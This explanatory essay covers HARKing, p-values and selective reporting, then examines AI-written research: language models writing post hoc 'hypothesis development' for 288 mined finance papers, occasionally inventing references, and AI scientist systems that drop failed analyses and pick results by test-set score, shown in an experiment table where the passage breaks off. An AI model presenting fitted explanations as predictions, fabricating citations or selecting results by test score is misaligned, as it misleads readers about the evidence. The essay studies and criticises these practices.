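# Post hoc hypothesizing and confirmatory framing in AI-written research reports

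## What is post hoc hypothesizing, and why does it mislead?

Post hoc hypothesizing means forming a hypothesis after seeing the results that it explains. Scientists do this all the time, and plenty of good science starts that way. It misleads when the written report hides it, because the hypothesis then reads like a prediction that the data confirmed. The social psychologist Norbert Kerr gave the hidden version its usual name in his 1998 paper *HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) counted about 5 citations of Kerr's paper a year between 2000 and 2010, and more than 150 a year in 2017 and 2018. By then many scientists were worried about how often published findings failed to hold up when studies were repeated, and HARKing was one suspected cause.

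Software can now write such reports too. An AI scientist system is software built on language models that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper with little or no human help. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, prefers the term "AI research agents" and rejects "scientist" for them. A writing assistant is a language model that drafts or edits a report on work that a person or another program has done. Either can produce a paper that misleads even though every number in it is correct.

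### The forms of HARKing

Kerr defines HARKing narrowly, as using a report's introduction to present a hypothesis formed after the results "as if it were an a priori hypothesis". An a priori hypothesis is one the researcher held beforehand. The introduction matters because readers look there to learn what the researcher expected.

Later writers distinguished different forms of the practice, and an example of Rubin's helps to tell them apart. A researcher has some students eat an apple every day for a week while others eat none. She measures a variety of outcomes and finds that the apple eaters' mood improved, though she had no particular expectation about mood. She then has to decide how to report the finding.

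She might construct a new hypothesis from the result and open the paper with it, as though she had designed the study to find out whether apples improve mood. Rubin calls this CHARKing, with a C for "constructing". Or she might search the literature for someone who had already proposed the idea and present that proposal as her starting point, which he calls RHARKing, with an R for "retrieving". In that case the hypothesis is older than the data, but she hadn't planned to test it when she collected them.

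Suppose she had begun by predicting that apples improve memory, and found no change in memory. Leaving that prediction out of the paper is SHARKing, where the S stands for "suppressing". It combines easily with the other two, since removing a failed prediction leaves room for a successful one.

She could also just tell the reader what happened. Hollenbeck and Wright (2017), in *Harking, Sharking, and Tharking*, call this Tharking: transparently hypothesizing after the results, in the discussion section. Their "Sharking" means secretly HARKing in the introduction and is unrelated to Rubin's suppression. They think Sharking is never justified and Tharking should be a regular part of every empirical paper.

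Kerr listed twelve harms of HARKing, including that it turns chance findings into theories that are hard to get rid of and withholds useful information about what didn't work. Rubin disputes the list, and thinks that once the results are known, constructing a hypothesis is never acceptable, retrieving one always is, and suppressing one is acceptable only if the study tested it poorly and it has no bearing on the conclusions. He also thinks it is premature to blame HARKing for low replication rates, partly because he doubts that whether a hypothesis came before or after the result matters to the evidence when the argument for the hypothesis doesn't depend on that result.

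### Exploring, testing and the p-value

An exploratory analysis looks for patterns without a fixed prediction. In a confirmatory test, the researcher fixes the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the relevant results. The results can then contradict the hypothesis, as happened with the memory prediction. The mood result could not contradict a hypothesis that the researcher built to fit it. Confirmatory framing is wording that presents a finding as the outcome of a planned test, whether or not the test was planned, such as "we hypothesized that", "as predicted", or "to test this, we".

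Most of these papers rely on the p-value. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, explains it with a simple trial. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or a placebo, then compare the two groups' average responses. The averages will differ a bit even if the treatment does nothing, because people vary. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as big as the observed one if the treatment had no effect, an assumption statisticians call the null hypothesis. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or less, a cut-off that Colquhoun calls entirely arbitrary.

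If a treatment does nothing, a properly run test of it will therefore still come out significant one time in twenty. But the chance that a significant result is wrong need not be 5%, because it also depends on how many of the tested ideas were true to begin with and on power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power when they decide how many people to recruit, but Colquhoun notes that many published studies fall well short of it.

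Two well-known abuses are p-hacking and selective reporting. P-hacking means trying several analyses until one is significant and reporting that one. The analyst might drop some outliers, look only at women, or swap one measure of mood for another. Selective reporting is broader, and means reporting some analyses and omitting others because of their results. Bishop (2026), in *Paper Mills*, gives the example of a study of 100 pollutants that reports only the one that showed a link with health.

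### How the numbers go wrong

When researchers test twenty false ideas, each test has a 95% chance of correctly coming out non-significant. If the tests are independent, meaning that one outcome doesn't affect the others, the chance that all twenty come out non-significant is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. With 100 such tests, as in Bishop's example, that chance is over 99%, and the expected number of false positives is five.

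Hollenbeck and Wright describe a hypothetical graduate student who is desperate for a job. The student sends 30 short survey measures to 2,000 online workers, who click through them in minutes, and then correlates every measure with every other. Twenty correlations are significant, but half of them make no sense. The student builds a causal story from the other ten, borrows theory from several literatures, and publishes the result in a top journal as a model conceived in advance. Nobody can replicate it. Thirty measures make 435 pairs, so at a 5% significance threshold, pure noise would produce about 22 significant correlations, roughly as many as the student found.

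Those sums assume that every idea was false, which is too gloomy. Colquhoun works a mixed case. A lab runs 1,000 tests, each of a different idea, and 10% of the ideas are true. With 80% power, the 100 true ideas yield 80 significant results. The 900 false ones yield 45, which is 5% of them. That makes 125 significant results, of which 80 are right, or 64%. (That this is the same figure as above is a coincidence.)

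Next, let the lab try each idea up to five times and report only the best try, as though it had been the only one. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the closely related case in which several independent teams study one question and at least one of them claims a finding. The probability that the claim is true is

$\frac{R(1-\beta^n)}{R+1-(1-\alpha)^n-R\beta^n}$

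where *R* is the ratio of true ideas to false ones (here 100 to 900, or 1/9), α is the significance level (0.05), β is the chance of missing a real effect (0.2) and *n* is the number of tries. With *n* = 5 the answer is about 33%. It is easy to see why by counting. Practically all of the 100 true ideas produce a significant result somewhere in five tries. But so do 23% of the 900 false ones, which is about 204. A hundred right out of 304 is a third. Each published paper looks exactly like a paper from the honest lab, and the reader who trusts it at 64% is trusting it about twice as much as he should.

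These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 10% of the ideas tested are true, which is a guess. If half of them are true, Colquhoun finds that only 6% of significant results are wrong after a single test. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, a published reply, argues that scientists who guess right at least 55% of the time already have the 5% error rate that people wrongly read into the p-value. This is a fair point, but hidden repetition raises the error rate for these scientists too. When half of the ideas are true, making five tries and reporting only the best one raises the share of wrong results from 6% to about 18%.

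The five tries must also be independent tests of the same idea, each with fresh data and the same power. Five analyses of a single dataset usually overlap, so they produce fewer false alarms than five new experiments would, but an analyst can run more than five.

If the tries concern five *different* ideas, the formula doesn't apply. If each idea has a 10% chance of being true, a significant result for any one of them is still right 64% of the time, however many of the others failed. HARKing still misleads in this case, because an idea picked out of a large dataset seldom starts with a 10% chance. If 1% of the candidates are true, the same arithmetic makes 86% of the significant results wrong. Ioannidis gives a more extreme example, in which a study with 60% power searches 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. A variant that just reaches significance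 has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of the ten. If the paper's introduction presents that variant as its sole prediction, after a paragraph of plausible biology, the reader will think it far more likely to be real than that.

Selecting experiments by their outcome distorts true findings as well. Colquhoun simulated 100,000 experiments in which the real difference between two groups was 1. Among those that reached significance, the measured difference averaged 1.14, because experiments that overestimated the difference by chance were more likely to reach significance. Overestimation caused by this kind of selection is called post hoc selection bias.

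### Why disclosure is what matters

Exploring data is fine. The lab that made five attempts did nothing wrong until it left the four failures out of its paper. Suppose it had reported all five results. A real effect, tested at 80% power, would hardly ever fail in four of five attempts, whereas a false idea would do so about a fifth of the time. On the same assumptions as before, a reader who knew about the four failures would put the chance that the idea is true at about a third of one percent. The reader who saw only the success put it at 64%, entirely because the other four results were omitted.

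A reader who knows how many tests were run can also apply a stricter cut-off for significance. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so with twenty tests and the usual cut-off of 0.05, a result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Colquhoun thinks this is too strict because it rejects real effects along with false ones, and he prefers less strict methods. But all these methods require the number of tests, which only the author can supply. The American Statistical Association made such disclosure a principle in *The ASA Statement on p values*: "Proper inference requires full reporting and transparency."

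Withholding an exploratory finding is sometimes worse than reporting it. In another of Hollenbeck and Wright's invented cases, epidemiologists test a drug against a new and deadly virus on 100 patients and find no significant benefit. They then split the data by sex. The correlation between treatment and survival is zero for men and 0.20 for women, which is still not significant with so few people. The result for women may well be noise, but it may also be the best lead anyone has. Hollenbeck and Wright argue that when stakes are high and data are scarce and costly, failing to report post hoc analysis openly may be unethical. The epidemiologists still must not write that they expected the drug to work in women.

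In preregistration, researchers record and date their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results, so that outsiders can check which parts of the paper were planned. Anything that appears only in the paper is exploratory. Preregistration helps only to the extent that the plan is specific and someone compares it with the paper.

### A form that already rewarded tidiness

Scientific papers misdescribed the work behind them long before AI wrote any. In a 1963 BBC radio talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the immunologist Peter Medawar answered yes, because the standard paper gives "a totally misleading narrative of the processes of thought" behind a discovery. He wasn't accusing scientists of falsifying their facts. He objected that a paper's author reports the results as if they had been gathered with no expectations, and only in the discussion pretends to wonder whether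 they mean anything. Medawar said that every experiment actually begins with an expectation, which determines which observations count as relevant.

Medawar's complaint is nearly the reverse of Kerr's. Medawar described scientists who have a hypothesis from the start and hide it, while HARKing scientists start with no hypothesis, or a different one, and claim to have held the reported one all along. Medawar wanted authors to move the discussion to the front of the paper and admit that hypotheses come from guesswork. HARKed papers also put a hypothesis at the front, so his remedy only works if authors are honest about when they made the guess.

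In *Writing the Empirical Journal Article*, a chapter for psychologists new to publishing, Daryl Bem told readers that they could write either the article they planned when they designed the study or the one that makes the most sense now that they have seen the results. He called the second the correct choice. He urged them to examine the data from every angle and go on a "fishing expedition", and he allowed that strong new findings might justify "subordinating or even ignoring" the original hypotheses. He also warned that chance can produce spurious findings, and said that a study designed to test a formal theory must report results that go against the theory. But for studies that began as a hunch, he thought that nobody cares about the author's wrong guesses. By the arithmetic above, the number of wrong guesses should matter a good deal to readers.

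In *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* (August 2026), the immunologist John Tregoning returns to Medawar's question and finds that the charge mostly still holds. He writes that the data in a paper's first figure often come from the last experiment anyone ran, and that sometimes the data come from unconnected studies, done by different people at different times and later fitted into one story. Abandoned lines of inquiry are left out. He doesn't regard the storytelling as a vice, since somebody has to put the pieces together, but he says publishers and reviewers put pressure on it. Publishers show little interest in negative results, and reviewers ask for "one last experiment" to complete a narrative that already requires a particular answer.

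## What happens when a language model writes the hypothesis after the result?

A person who HARKs must think of the hypothesis, which takes some work and knowledge of the field. In late 2023 Mihail Velikov, a finance professor at Penn State, had software that produced statistical reports on patterns in stock returns. The reports looked like published papers except that they didn't explain the patterns. Velikov recalls in Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* that he realized language models "might be really good at coming up with stories".

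In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) describe how they mined company accounts for patterns and had language models write 288 complete papers about them. In every paper, the model wrote the hypothesis after the result was known. They present this partly as a demonstration of efficiency and partly as a warning about "industrialized HARKing", and they cite the papers under the name I. M. Harking.

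### From 31,460 signals to 288 papers

The patterns concern "signals", numbers computed from a company's accounts that might predict whether its stock will outperform others. To test a signal, a researcher sorts stocks into groups by its value and calculates what an investor would have earned by buying the group at one end and betting against the group at the other. The t-statistic is the average return on the combined trades divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. A t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

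The candidate signals were generated in bulk. Their number matches a method in Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022). *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* divides each of 242 financial quantities, and each quantity's change since the year before, by 65 quantities from the same set, which gives 242 × 65 × 2 = 31,460 signals. Novy-Marx and Velikov then filtered the list.

| Requirement | Signals left |
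|---|---|
| All candidates | 31,460 |
| No duplicates | 29,315 |
| At least 30 stocks in each period | 25,852 |
| Data running to December 2023 | 19,834 |
| At least 360 months of data | 17,074 |
| Significant with stocks sorted into tenths | 7,102 |
| Also significant with stocks sorted into fifths | 1,249 |
| Also significant with New York Stock Exchange firms setting the group boundaries | 808 |
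| Also significant with bigger firms counting for more | 640 |
| Also significant after allowing for six known factors | 183 |
| Also significant beyond closely related published signals | 96 |

If all 17,074 signals had been noise, about 854 would have passed the first statistical test. Since 7,102 passed, the accounts probably contain a good amount of real information about returns. Some of the 96 survivors could still be noise, though. Every cut-off in the authors' table is the ordinary 1.96, with no adjustment for the number of signals tried, and 96 is well below the 854 that could pass a single test by chance. But each survivor had to pass six tests, and noise that passes one won't always pass the rest.

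Up to this point the work involved no language model. Conventional code produced the numbers, and the models then wrote about them, serving as writing assistants in the sense introduced earlier.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo named each signal. The authors praise the names for capturing the economics, and some do. For example, the model named current assets divided by a common measure of operating earnings "Operating Liquidity Margin". Other names don't fit their signals. The model named the change in a firm's common stock divided by its cost of goods sold "Inventory Efficiency Ratio", although the signal doesn't include inventory and the authors had told the model to avoid the word "ratio". It named the change in common stock divided by receivables "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", although that signal includes neither inventory nor cash flow.

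Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the papers from the statistical reports. The introduction prompt began with an instruction to discuss the named signal "that predicts stock returns", so it already stated the result. After two paragraphs of motivation, Claude had to write three paragraphs, about 300 words, headed "Hypothesis Development". For this part, Claude was instructed to "present economic mechanisms linking the signal to returns", draw on established theory, argue step by step, and support each claim with citations. It then had to summarize the results in three paragraphs, beginning with the strongest one.

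This prompt doesn't instruct Claude to lie about what came first, but a reader who sees a section on hypothesis development followed by results that agree with it will assume the hypothesis came before the results. The misleading names could make this worse, since the same prompt gave Claude the invented name as the thing to explain. Claude could end up writing a theory of why inventory efficiency matters based on a variable that isn't calculated from inventory.

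In a preliminary check, the authors also found that Claude mostly cited the famous papers correctly but occasionally made up references when it needed something more specific or recent. This matters particularly for HARKing because readers take a citation in a hypothesis section as evidence that someone had reason to expect the effect before the study, and a made-up reference gives them false evidence of that.

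The mining and testing took about a day of computing. Novy-Marx and Velikov report that each paper then took less than a minute. Their published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (*Journal of Economic Literature*, 2026), has 95 signals. For that version, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote four papers on each signal, 380 in all. Penn State calls the papers nearly indistinguishable from human work but describes no test in which readers tried to tell them apart. It's safer to say that they have all the parts of a finance paper in the right order.

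### One result, several explanations

There are fewer findings than papers. In the January 2025 list of signals, 37 are the change in a firm's common stock divided by something else, and 22 are the change in its long-term debt issuance divided by something else. So about 60% of the papers are variations on two themes, firms issuing shares and firms borrowing, which were both already in the literature. Each variation still got its own name and economic rationale three times.

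The papers on any one signal report the same results but give different hypotheses. In the later run, according to the summary on Velikov's site, Novy-Marx and Velikov had the model write one paper based on slow diffusion of information, one on production-based pricing, one on consumption-based pricing, and one in which it could choose the theory.

These explanations differ widely for a signal built on newly issued shares, which tend to precede low returns. A slow-diffusion paper might argue that managers sell shares when they know the price is too high, and that the price sinks over the months other investors take to catch on. A production-based paper might argue that firms issue shares to fund new projects when investors are content with a low return, so the low returns that follow are what investors agreed to. A consumption-based paper might argue that these stocks hold their value in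 hard times, when households have to cut their spending, and that people accept a lower return in exchange for this protection.

Each of these mechanisms might account for some of the effect, and a careful author could say so. But they can't all be the main explanation, because they differ on whether investors are making a mistake. Only on the slow-diffusion account are they making one, and only on that account should the pattern shrink once enough of them have read about it. Chen and colleagues argue that if investors learned about a genuine risk from an academic paper, they would sell the risky stocks and buy the safe ones, and the gap in returns would grow.

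The results in the generated papers don't show which of these accounts is right, because they all rest on the same tests of the same signal. Someone would have to work out what each hypothesis implies beyond the original pattern and check whether it holds. Novy-Marx and Velikov planned something like this, such as checking for a stronger effect among small firms or in market downturns if a hypothesis implied one. In January 2025 they had not yet tested the mechanisms in the 288 papers this way, even against the data they already had.

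### Asking for an introduction to a table

Many more people will paste a table of results into a chat window and ask for help with the introduction than will mine 31,460 signals. The researcher from the apple study, for example, measured a variety of outcomes and found an unexpected effect on mood. She gives a writing assistant the table and asks for a good opening to the paper.

Introductions in psychology journals normally move from a general problem to a theory to a hypothesis, and the assistant will most likely follow that pattern. It can easily find reasons why fruit might improve mood, and after a paragraph of them, the obvious next sentence is "we therefore hypothesized that eating apples would improve mood." That sentence is false because the hypothesis came after the result, though nobody intended to deceive. The researcher may not notice, since the sentence sounds like those in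 other introductions she has read and the argument leading up to it is quite good.

The assistant can't get this right from the table alone, because a table of results doesn't record what anyone expected. She might have predicted the effect on mood, an effect on memory, or nothing at all, and the numbers would be the same. Anything the assistant writes about her expectations is a guess unless she tells it what they were. A person who HARKs knows the real order of events and can be asked about it. When an assistant drafts the introduction, it writes about the hypothesis without knowing that order, even though the researcher does.

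General instructions to be careful don't fix this. Novy-Marx and Velikov told Claude to avoid speculating beyond the data and to distinguish correlation from causation. A paper can follow both of these sensible rules and still present an after-the-fact explanation as a prediction. Several of their other instructions, such as emphasizing novel findings and ending with broader implications, encourage overclaiming. They are normal advice for writing an introduction but bad advice for reporting a pattern found in a search.

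The authors found that slight changes to a prompt could produce very different narratives and levels of rigour, and they think that explicit instructions to be sceptical and restrained would reduce the risk of HARKing. That seems likely, but they report no comparison of prompts to show by how much. They also had no figures for how often the drafts claimed more than the results supported, though they planned to extract the main hypotheses from each paper by hand and compare them with the statistical findings. For the apple study, telling the model "I had no prediction about mood" would be the most useful instruction.

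A language model that learns to write introductions from published articles is learning from authors who often wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results (HARKing). Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, collected six surveys in which researchers in psychology and management admitted to HARKing or something close to it at least once. The rates ranged from 27% of 2,155 American psychologists to 58% of 1,166 personality and social psychologists, and averaged 43%. Rubin thinks these are probably underestimates, because people underreport what they regard as bad behaviour. He also describes a comparison from one branch of psychology in which 215 published articles contained a higher share of supported hypotheses than 127 unpublished dissertations.

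### Does it matter when the hypothesis came?

Novy-Marx and Velikov open their paper with a junior professor who submits a well-written study whose hypotheses fit the data. They then ask, "Should it matter if an AI system generated these hypotheses after seeing the results?"

There is a respectable case that it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis came before or after the result. Few great discoveries followed the official order, with the hypothesis first. Novy-Marx and Velikov mention the legend that Newton saw an apple fall and worked out gravitation afterwards. Nobody thinks less of the theory for that, and whether gravity explains the apple's fall surely doesn't depend on when Newton thought of it.

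Rubin makes the case more carefully. He borrows from the philosopher John Worrall the idea that evidence can test a hypothesis as long as nobody used that evidence to construct it. Whether the hypothesis came before the evidence is only a rough guide to whether the two are independent. In his example, a researcher predicts that expressing prejudice raises self-esteem but finds that it lowers it. She can't explain the result, so she files it away. Two years later she reads a paper by another group, who know nothing of her study and propose that prejudice lowers self-esteem. Her data are a fair test of their hypothesis even though she collected them first. If the group had proposed that prejudice makes no difference, the same data would have counted against their hypothesis.

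Rubin argues that a hypothesis built from the data can still be good if the data came from a severe test, meaning one that would be unlikely to support a false hypothesis. He imagines two people who know that a coin is biased but not which way. One tosses it three times, gets two tails, and concludes that it favours tails. The other tosses it 100 times, gets 66 heads, and concludes that it favours heads. Both fitted their hypotheses to the results, but the second conclusion deserves far more trust. If the coin lands heads two times in three, three tosses will give more tails than heads about a quarter of the time, while 100 tosses will do so less than one time in a thousand.

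I think the coin example is where the trouble starts for AI-written papers.

In Rubin's example, two researchers have a single coin and know in advance that it is biased. Suppose instead that someone tosses 17,074 coins a hundred times each, and that all but ten are fair. About 15 of the fair coins will come up heads 66 times or more. If the ten biased coins land heads two times in three, about six of them will too. Anyone who picks one of these roughly 21 coins and writes a paper on why it favours heads will be wrong more often than right, even though the coin's hundred tosses look just like those in Rubin's example.

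The probability that a coin with lopsided flips is biased depends on how many biased coins were in the pile. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni builds on this point in *HARKing*. He argues that choosing hypotheses after seeing the data can make published findings more or less reliable, depending on whether those hypotheses are more likely to be true than the ones researchers would have chosen beforehand. In Colquhoun's honest lab, where 10% of the ideas were true, 36% of the significant results were wrong. If hindsight leads researchers to hypotheses that are true 30% of the time, that figure drops to 13%, so HARKing makes the findings more reliable. If it leads them to hypotheses that are true less than 10% of the time, the figure rises above 36%.

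Mohseni considers HARKing undesirable because it withholds information. He says it does harm because readers assume the hypothesis had more support before the study than it did, and so become too confident in it. This seems right, and it answers the point about Newton's diary. The date of a hypothesis doesn't itself change the evidence, but readers use it to infer how the author came by the hypothesis, so a false date misleads them.

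Hindsight might lead to better hypotheses if a knowledgeable researcher looks over her significant results and throws out the ones that make no sense. Even the desperate graduate student in Hollenbeck and Wright's example did this, discarding half of the twenty correlations because no story would fit them. That filter is weak, but Novy-Marx and Velikov's pipeline had none, and it produced three explanations for every one of its 96 signals.

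Rubin has a different reason for tolerating hypotheses that a researcher finds in the literature after seeing the result. In the old joke, the Texas sharpshooter fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Rubin says that someone who retrieves an existing hypothesis is more like a sharpshooter who dusts off the wall and finds that his bullet hit a target somebody else painted years ago. Claude had instructions to draw on established theories, so it may have retrieved an existing hypothesis rather than invented one to fit the result.

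But the established theories are very general. The theory that information diffuses slowly is much older than the ratio of the change in common stock to the cost of goods sold, and it made no prediction about that ratio. Claude had to construct the connection, and it did so to fit the result. A model with decades of finance theory to draw on can also find an established theory that roughly fits almost any result, so finding one is not impressive.

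### What a plausible story is worth

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to express this. Let *M* be the claim that a particular mechanism is real, and *S* the fact that the paper contains a plausible story about it. Then

$\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(\text{not }M\mid S)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(S\mid \text{not }M)}$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such a story turns up when the mechanism is real with how often it turns up when it isn't.

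A human theorist might produce a convincing story for 90% of real mechanisms but only 30% of false ones, because the false ones tend to clash with something she knows. (These numbers are invented.) She is then three times as likely to produce a convincing story if the mechanism is real, so her story raises a 10% chance that it is real to 25%. If a language model produces a convincing story every time, whether or not the mechanism is real, its story leaves the chance at 10%.

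A planned test provides much stronger evidence. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, a significant result is sixteen times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Such a result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 64%, the same figure as for Colquhoun's honest lab earlier. The factor is sixteen only because a false hypothesis would usually fail the test. A hypothesis that the model fitted to the result could not have failed, so its agreement with that result is no evidence for it.

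Novy-Marx and Velikov didn't measure the ratio directly. They had Claude write only about signals that had passed every test, so the experiment had no control. They could easily add one by including signals known to be noise and checking whether Claude declined to explain them. Still, their experiment gives good reason to think that the ratio is close to 1. Claude wrote several explanations for every signal, and where those explanations exclude one another, at most one can be right. If three papers give mutually exclusive explanations, for example, their average chance of being right is at most one in three. The wrong explanations were still plausible, and Claude produced them on request, in under a minute each.

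This argument is about one way of using a model, and a different prompt could change the ratio. The prompt for the introduction did not give Claude the option to say it could find no good explanation. If a model had that option and used it more often for noise than for real effects, its stories would again be some evidence that an effect was real.

The argument also concerns only the existence of the story. Its content may be worth more if it implies something that nobody has looked at yet. Novy-Marx and Velikov recommend judging economic stories partly by the new predictions they make beyond the finding they were built to explain. For example, a slow-diffusion story might imply that the pattern will be stronger among firms that few analysts follow. A positive result from a test of that prediction, with the usual power and cut-off, could multiply the story's odds by sixteen, as in any other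 planned test. This holds even though the story was written after the original finding, as long as the new prediction came before the new result.

### How well did the published explanations do?

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann tested whether the explanations in real finance papers help separate real patterns from flukes. If they do, patterns that come with a theory should hold up better in later years than patterns found by blind searching.

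They took about 200 predictors of stock returns from academic journals. For each one, they searched their 29,315 accounting ratios for those with a t-statistic above 2 over the years the original paper covered. This typically gave around 6,000 mined signals to compare with each published one. They scaled every signal to earn 1% a month in the original period, then looked at what it earned afterwards.

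In the June 2024 draft, Chen and colleagues report that the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ones kept 51%, a difference of 0.02% a month for the scaled signals. Peer review, which takes roughly five years for a finance paper, added almost nothing to how well the returns lasted.

These data also show little sign that a more elaborate explanation made a pattern more trustworthy. Predictors that the original papers attributed to risk lost about 71% of their returns afterwards, against 42% for the rest, though there were only 36 of them and the difference was only marginally significant. Twenty-five predictors came with a mathematical model, and among these, the more rigorous the model, the worse the later returns. That group is too small to conclude that mathematics is harmful.

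Blind searching failed when the researchers also tried it on stock ticker symbols. They formed 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in the tickers, such as buying companies whose ticker starts with A and betting against those whose ticker starts with B. Signals that passed the same statistical screen earned about zero afterwards. The accounting search was almost ten times as large and did far better, because accounting data contain information about companies, unlike ticker letters. This fits Mohseni's account well, since the number of real patterns to find mattered much more than the number of places searched.

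On the patterns themselves, this evidence supports the defenders of hindsight. Signals found by searching the data without a hypothesis did about as well as signals published in journals, so the 96 signals in Novy-Marx and Velikov's papers may well be worth having. They will probably still earn less in future than the papers' tables show. Returns fall after the period originally studied, presumably in part because of post hoc selection bias and probably in part because traders exploit the pattern.

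This result supports the critics' view of the explanations. If a peer-reviewed theory for a pattern barely changes the forecast, then the theory was weak evidence that the pattern would last, which is about what one would expect if many authors had found the pattern first and written the theory to fit it. Novy-Marx and Velikov read the result this way, and add that reviewers and editors often insist on an "economic story" even when other people could explain the result much better. A language model can now write that story with almost no effort, which makes the story even weaker evidence for a reader.

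The comparison can't show that predictions are no better than explanations fitted to the results, because nobody knows which of the published theories came before the results. It also covers only papers from one field, dated 1973 to 2016. In a newer version of the paper, quoted by himaginary (2026) in a blog post of the same title, the authors say they can't identify the economic mechanism behind the lack of outperformance, which is better than inventing one after the fact.

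They did find a few signs of better performance in that version, among predictors whose discoverers took no side on the theory. The 2024 draft puts 46 of 199 predictors in this group. One is the size effect, the tendency of small companies' stocks to earn more than large ones'. Banz reported it in 1981 and concluded that "the size effect exists but it is not at all clear why it exists".

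## How do failed analyses drop out of an AI-written report?

Novy-Marx and Velikov filtered their signals with ordinary code and published how many candidates each filter removed. An AI scientist system does the filtering itself. It runs many versions of an experiment and writes a paper about the ones that look best. The paper can leave out the rejected versions even if no one told the system to hide them.

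Two systems with public code show how failed analyses drop out. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities that turns a broad topic into a finished machine learning paper. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts from a person's research idea and carries out the remaining research work.

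### From the idea to the draft

The AI Scientist v2 begins by generating ideas, each with a hypothesis and a list of planned experiments. It then works through four stages. First, it gets a basic prototype to run. Second, it tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that stay fixed while a model trains. Third, it carries out the main research plan. Fourth, it runs ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see how much it matters.

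Within each stage, the system searches a tree of attempts. Each attempt, or node, consists of a plan, a script, the results and some figures. The system marks a node as "buggy" if the script crashes or if a second model, which can read images, finds a fault in the figures, such as a missing legend or a misleading plot. The system then picks several nodes to build on. Sometimes it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks a working node and tries to improve it. A language model guides the choice of working nodes, based on the performance numbers, the course of training and the quality of the plots.

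At the end of a stage, a language model selects the best-performing node, and the next stage starts from there. The other branches stay in the system's records, but later stages don't build on them. The paper's main experiment therefore develops from the nodes selected in earlier stages.

Much of this loss is harmless. A crash caused by a typing error isn't evidence against the hypothesis, and readers don't want a list of such crashes. But the search also drops experiments that ran correctly and gave disappointing results, which readers would want to know about.

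The AI Scientist v2 has a safeguard against lucky results. After choosing the best experiment in a stage, it reruns that experiment several times with different random seeds, which determine the random parts of training, and calculates a mean and standard deviation. If the experiment won because of a lucky seed, the new runs will mostly correct the inflated score. They can't correct for luck that comes from the particular test data, because every rerun uses the same data. Readers also can't tell from the reruns how many other experiments lost.

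Agent Laboratory assigns language models roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer. They review the literature, agree on a plan and prepare the data. A module called mle-solver then writes programs to carry out the plan. When a program runs, a language model scores it from 0 to 1 on how well the code and its output match the plan's goals. The module keeps a pool of the top-scoring programs. At each step it tries several changes at once and replaces the pool's weakest program with the best result. It also has instructions to reflect on how to raise the score.

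A score for following the plan may still depend on good results, because the output counts towards the score and the plan in this kind of research is usually to beat an earlier method. A program that carries out the plan faithfully but doesn't beat the earlier method may therefore score badly.

The PhD and postdoc agents next discuss the results until they agree on an interpretation that could contribute to "a compelling academic paper". The draft has eight standard sections, from the abstract to the discussion, and none is for failed attempts. Three language models then score the draft as peer reviewers would. If the scores are low, the PhD agent can send the project back to an earlier step, such as the experiments. A disappointing result can therefore lead to a new round of work before any reader sees it.

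### Choosing by the test score

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports four experiments on both systems. The most relevant one here examined how the systems choose which result to keep.

Machine learning researchers normally split their data into three sets. They fit a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and save the test set for a final check. The test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new data only if the test set played no part in choosing the model. A researcher who tries many versions on the test set and reports the best one is doing something very close to p-hacking.

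To study this, Luo and colleagues invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, that they believed appeared nowhere online. The language models inside these systems were trained on much of the internet, so a good result on a familiar dataset might come from memory. Each item in the task is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might accept a row only if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The system gets labelled examples and has to build a program that labels new rows correctly. Inventing the task also let the researchers control its difficulty and the amount of noise in the data.

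They had each system carry out full research projects on this task. From each project's records, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and gave them to the part of the system that picks a winner. Then they reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else alone, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best.

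A system that chose by validation scores would pick the same candidates in both conditions. Luo and colleagues used 20 projects and repeated each choice ten times, which gave 200 choices per system in each condition.

| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
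| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

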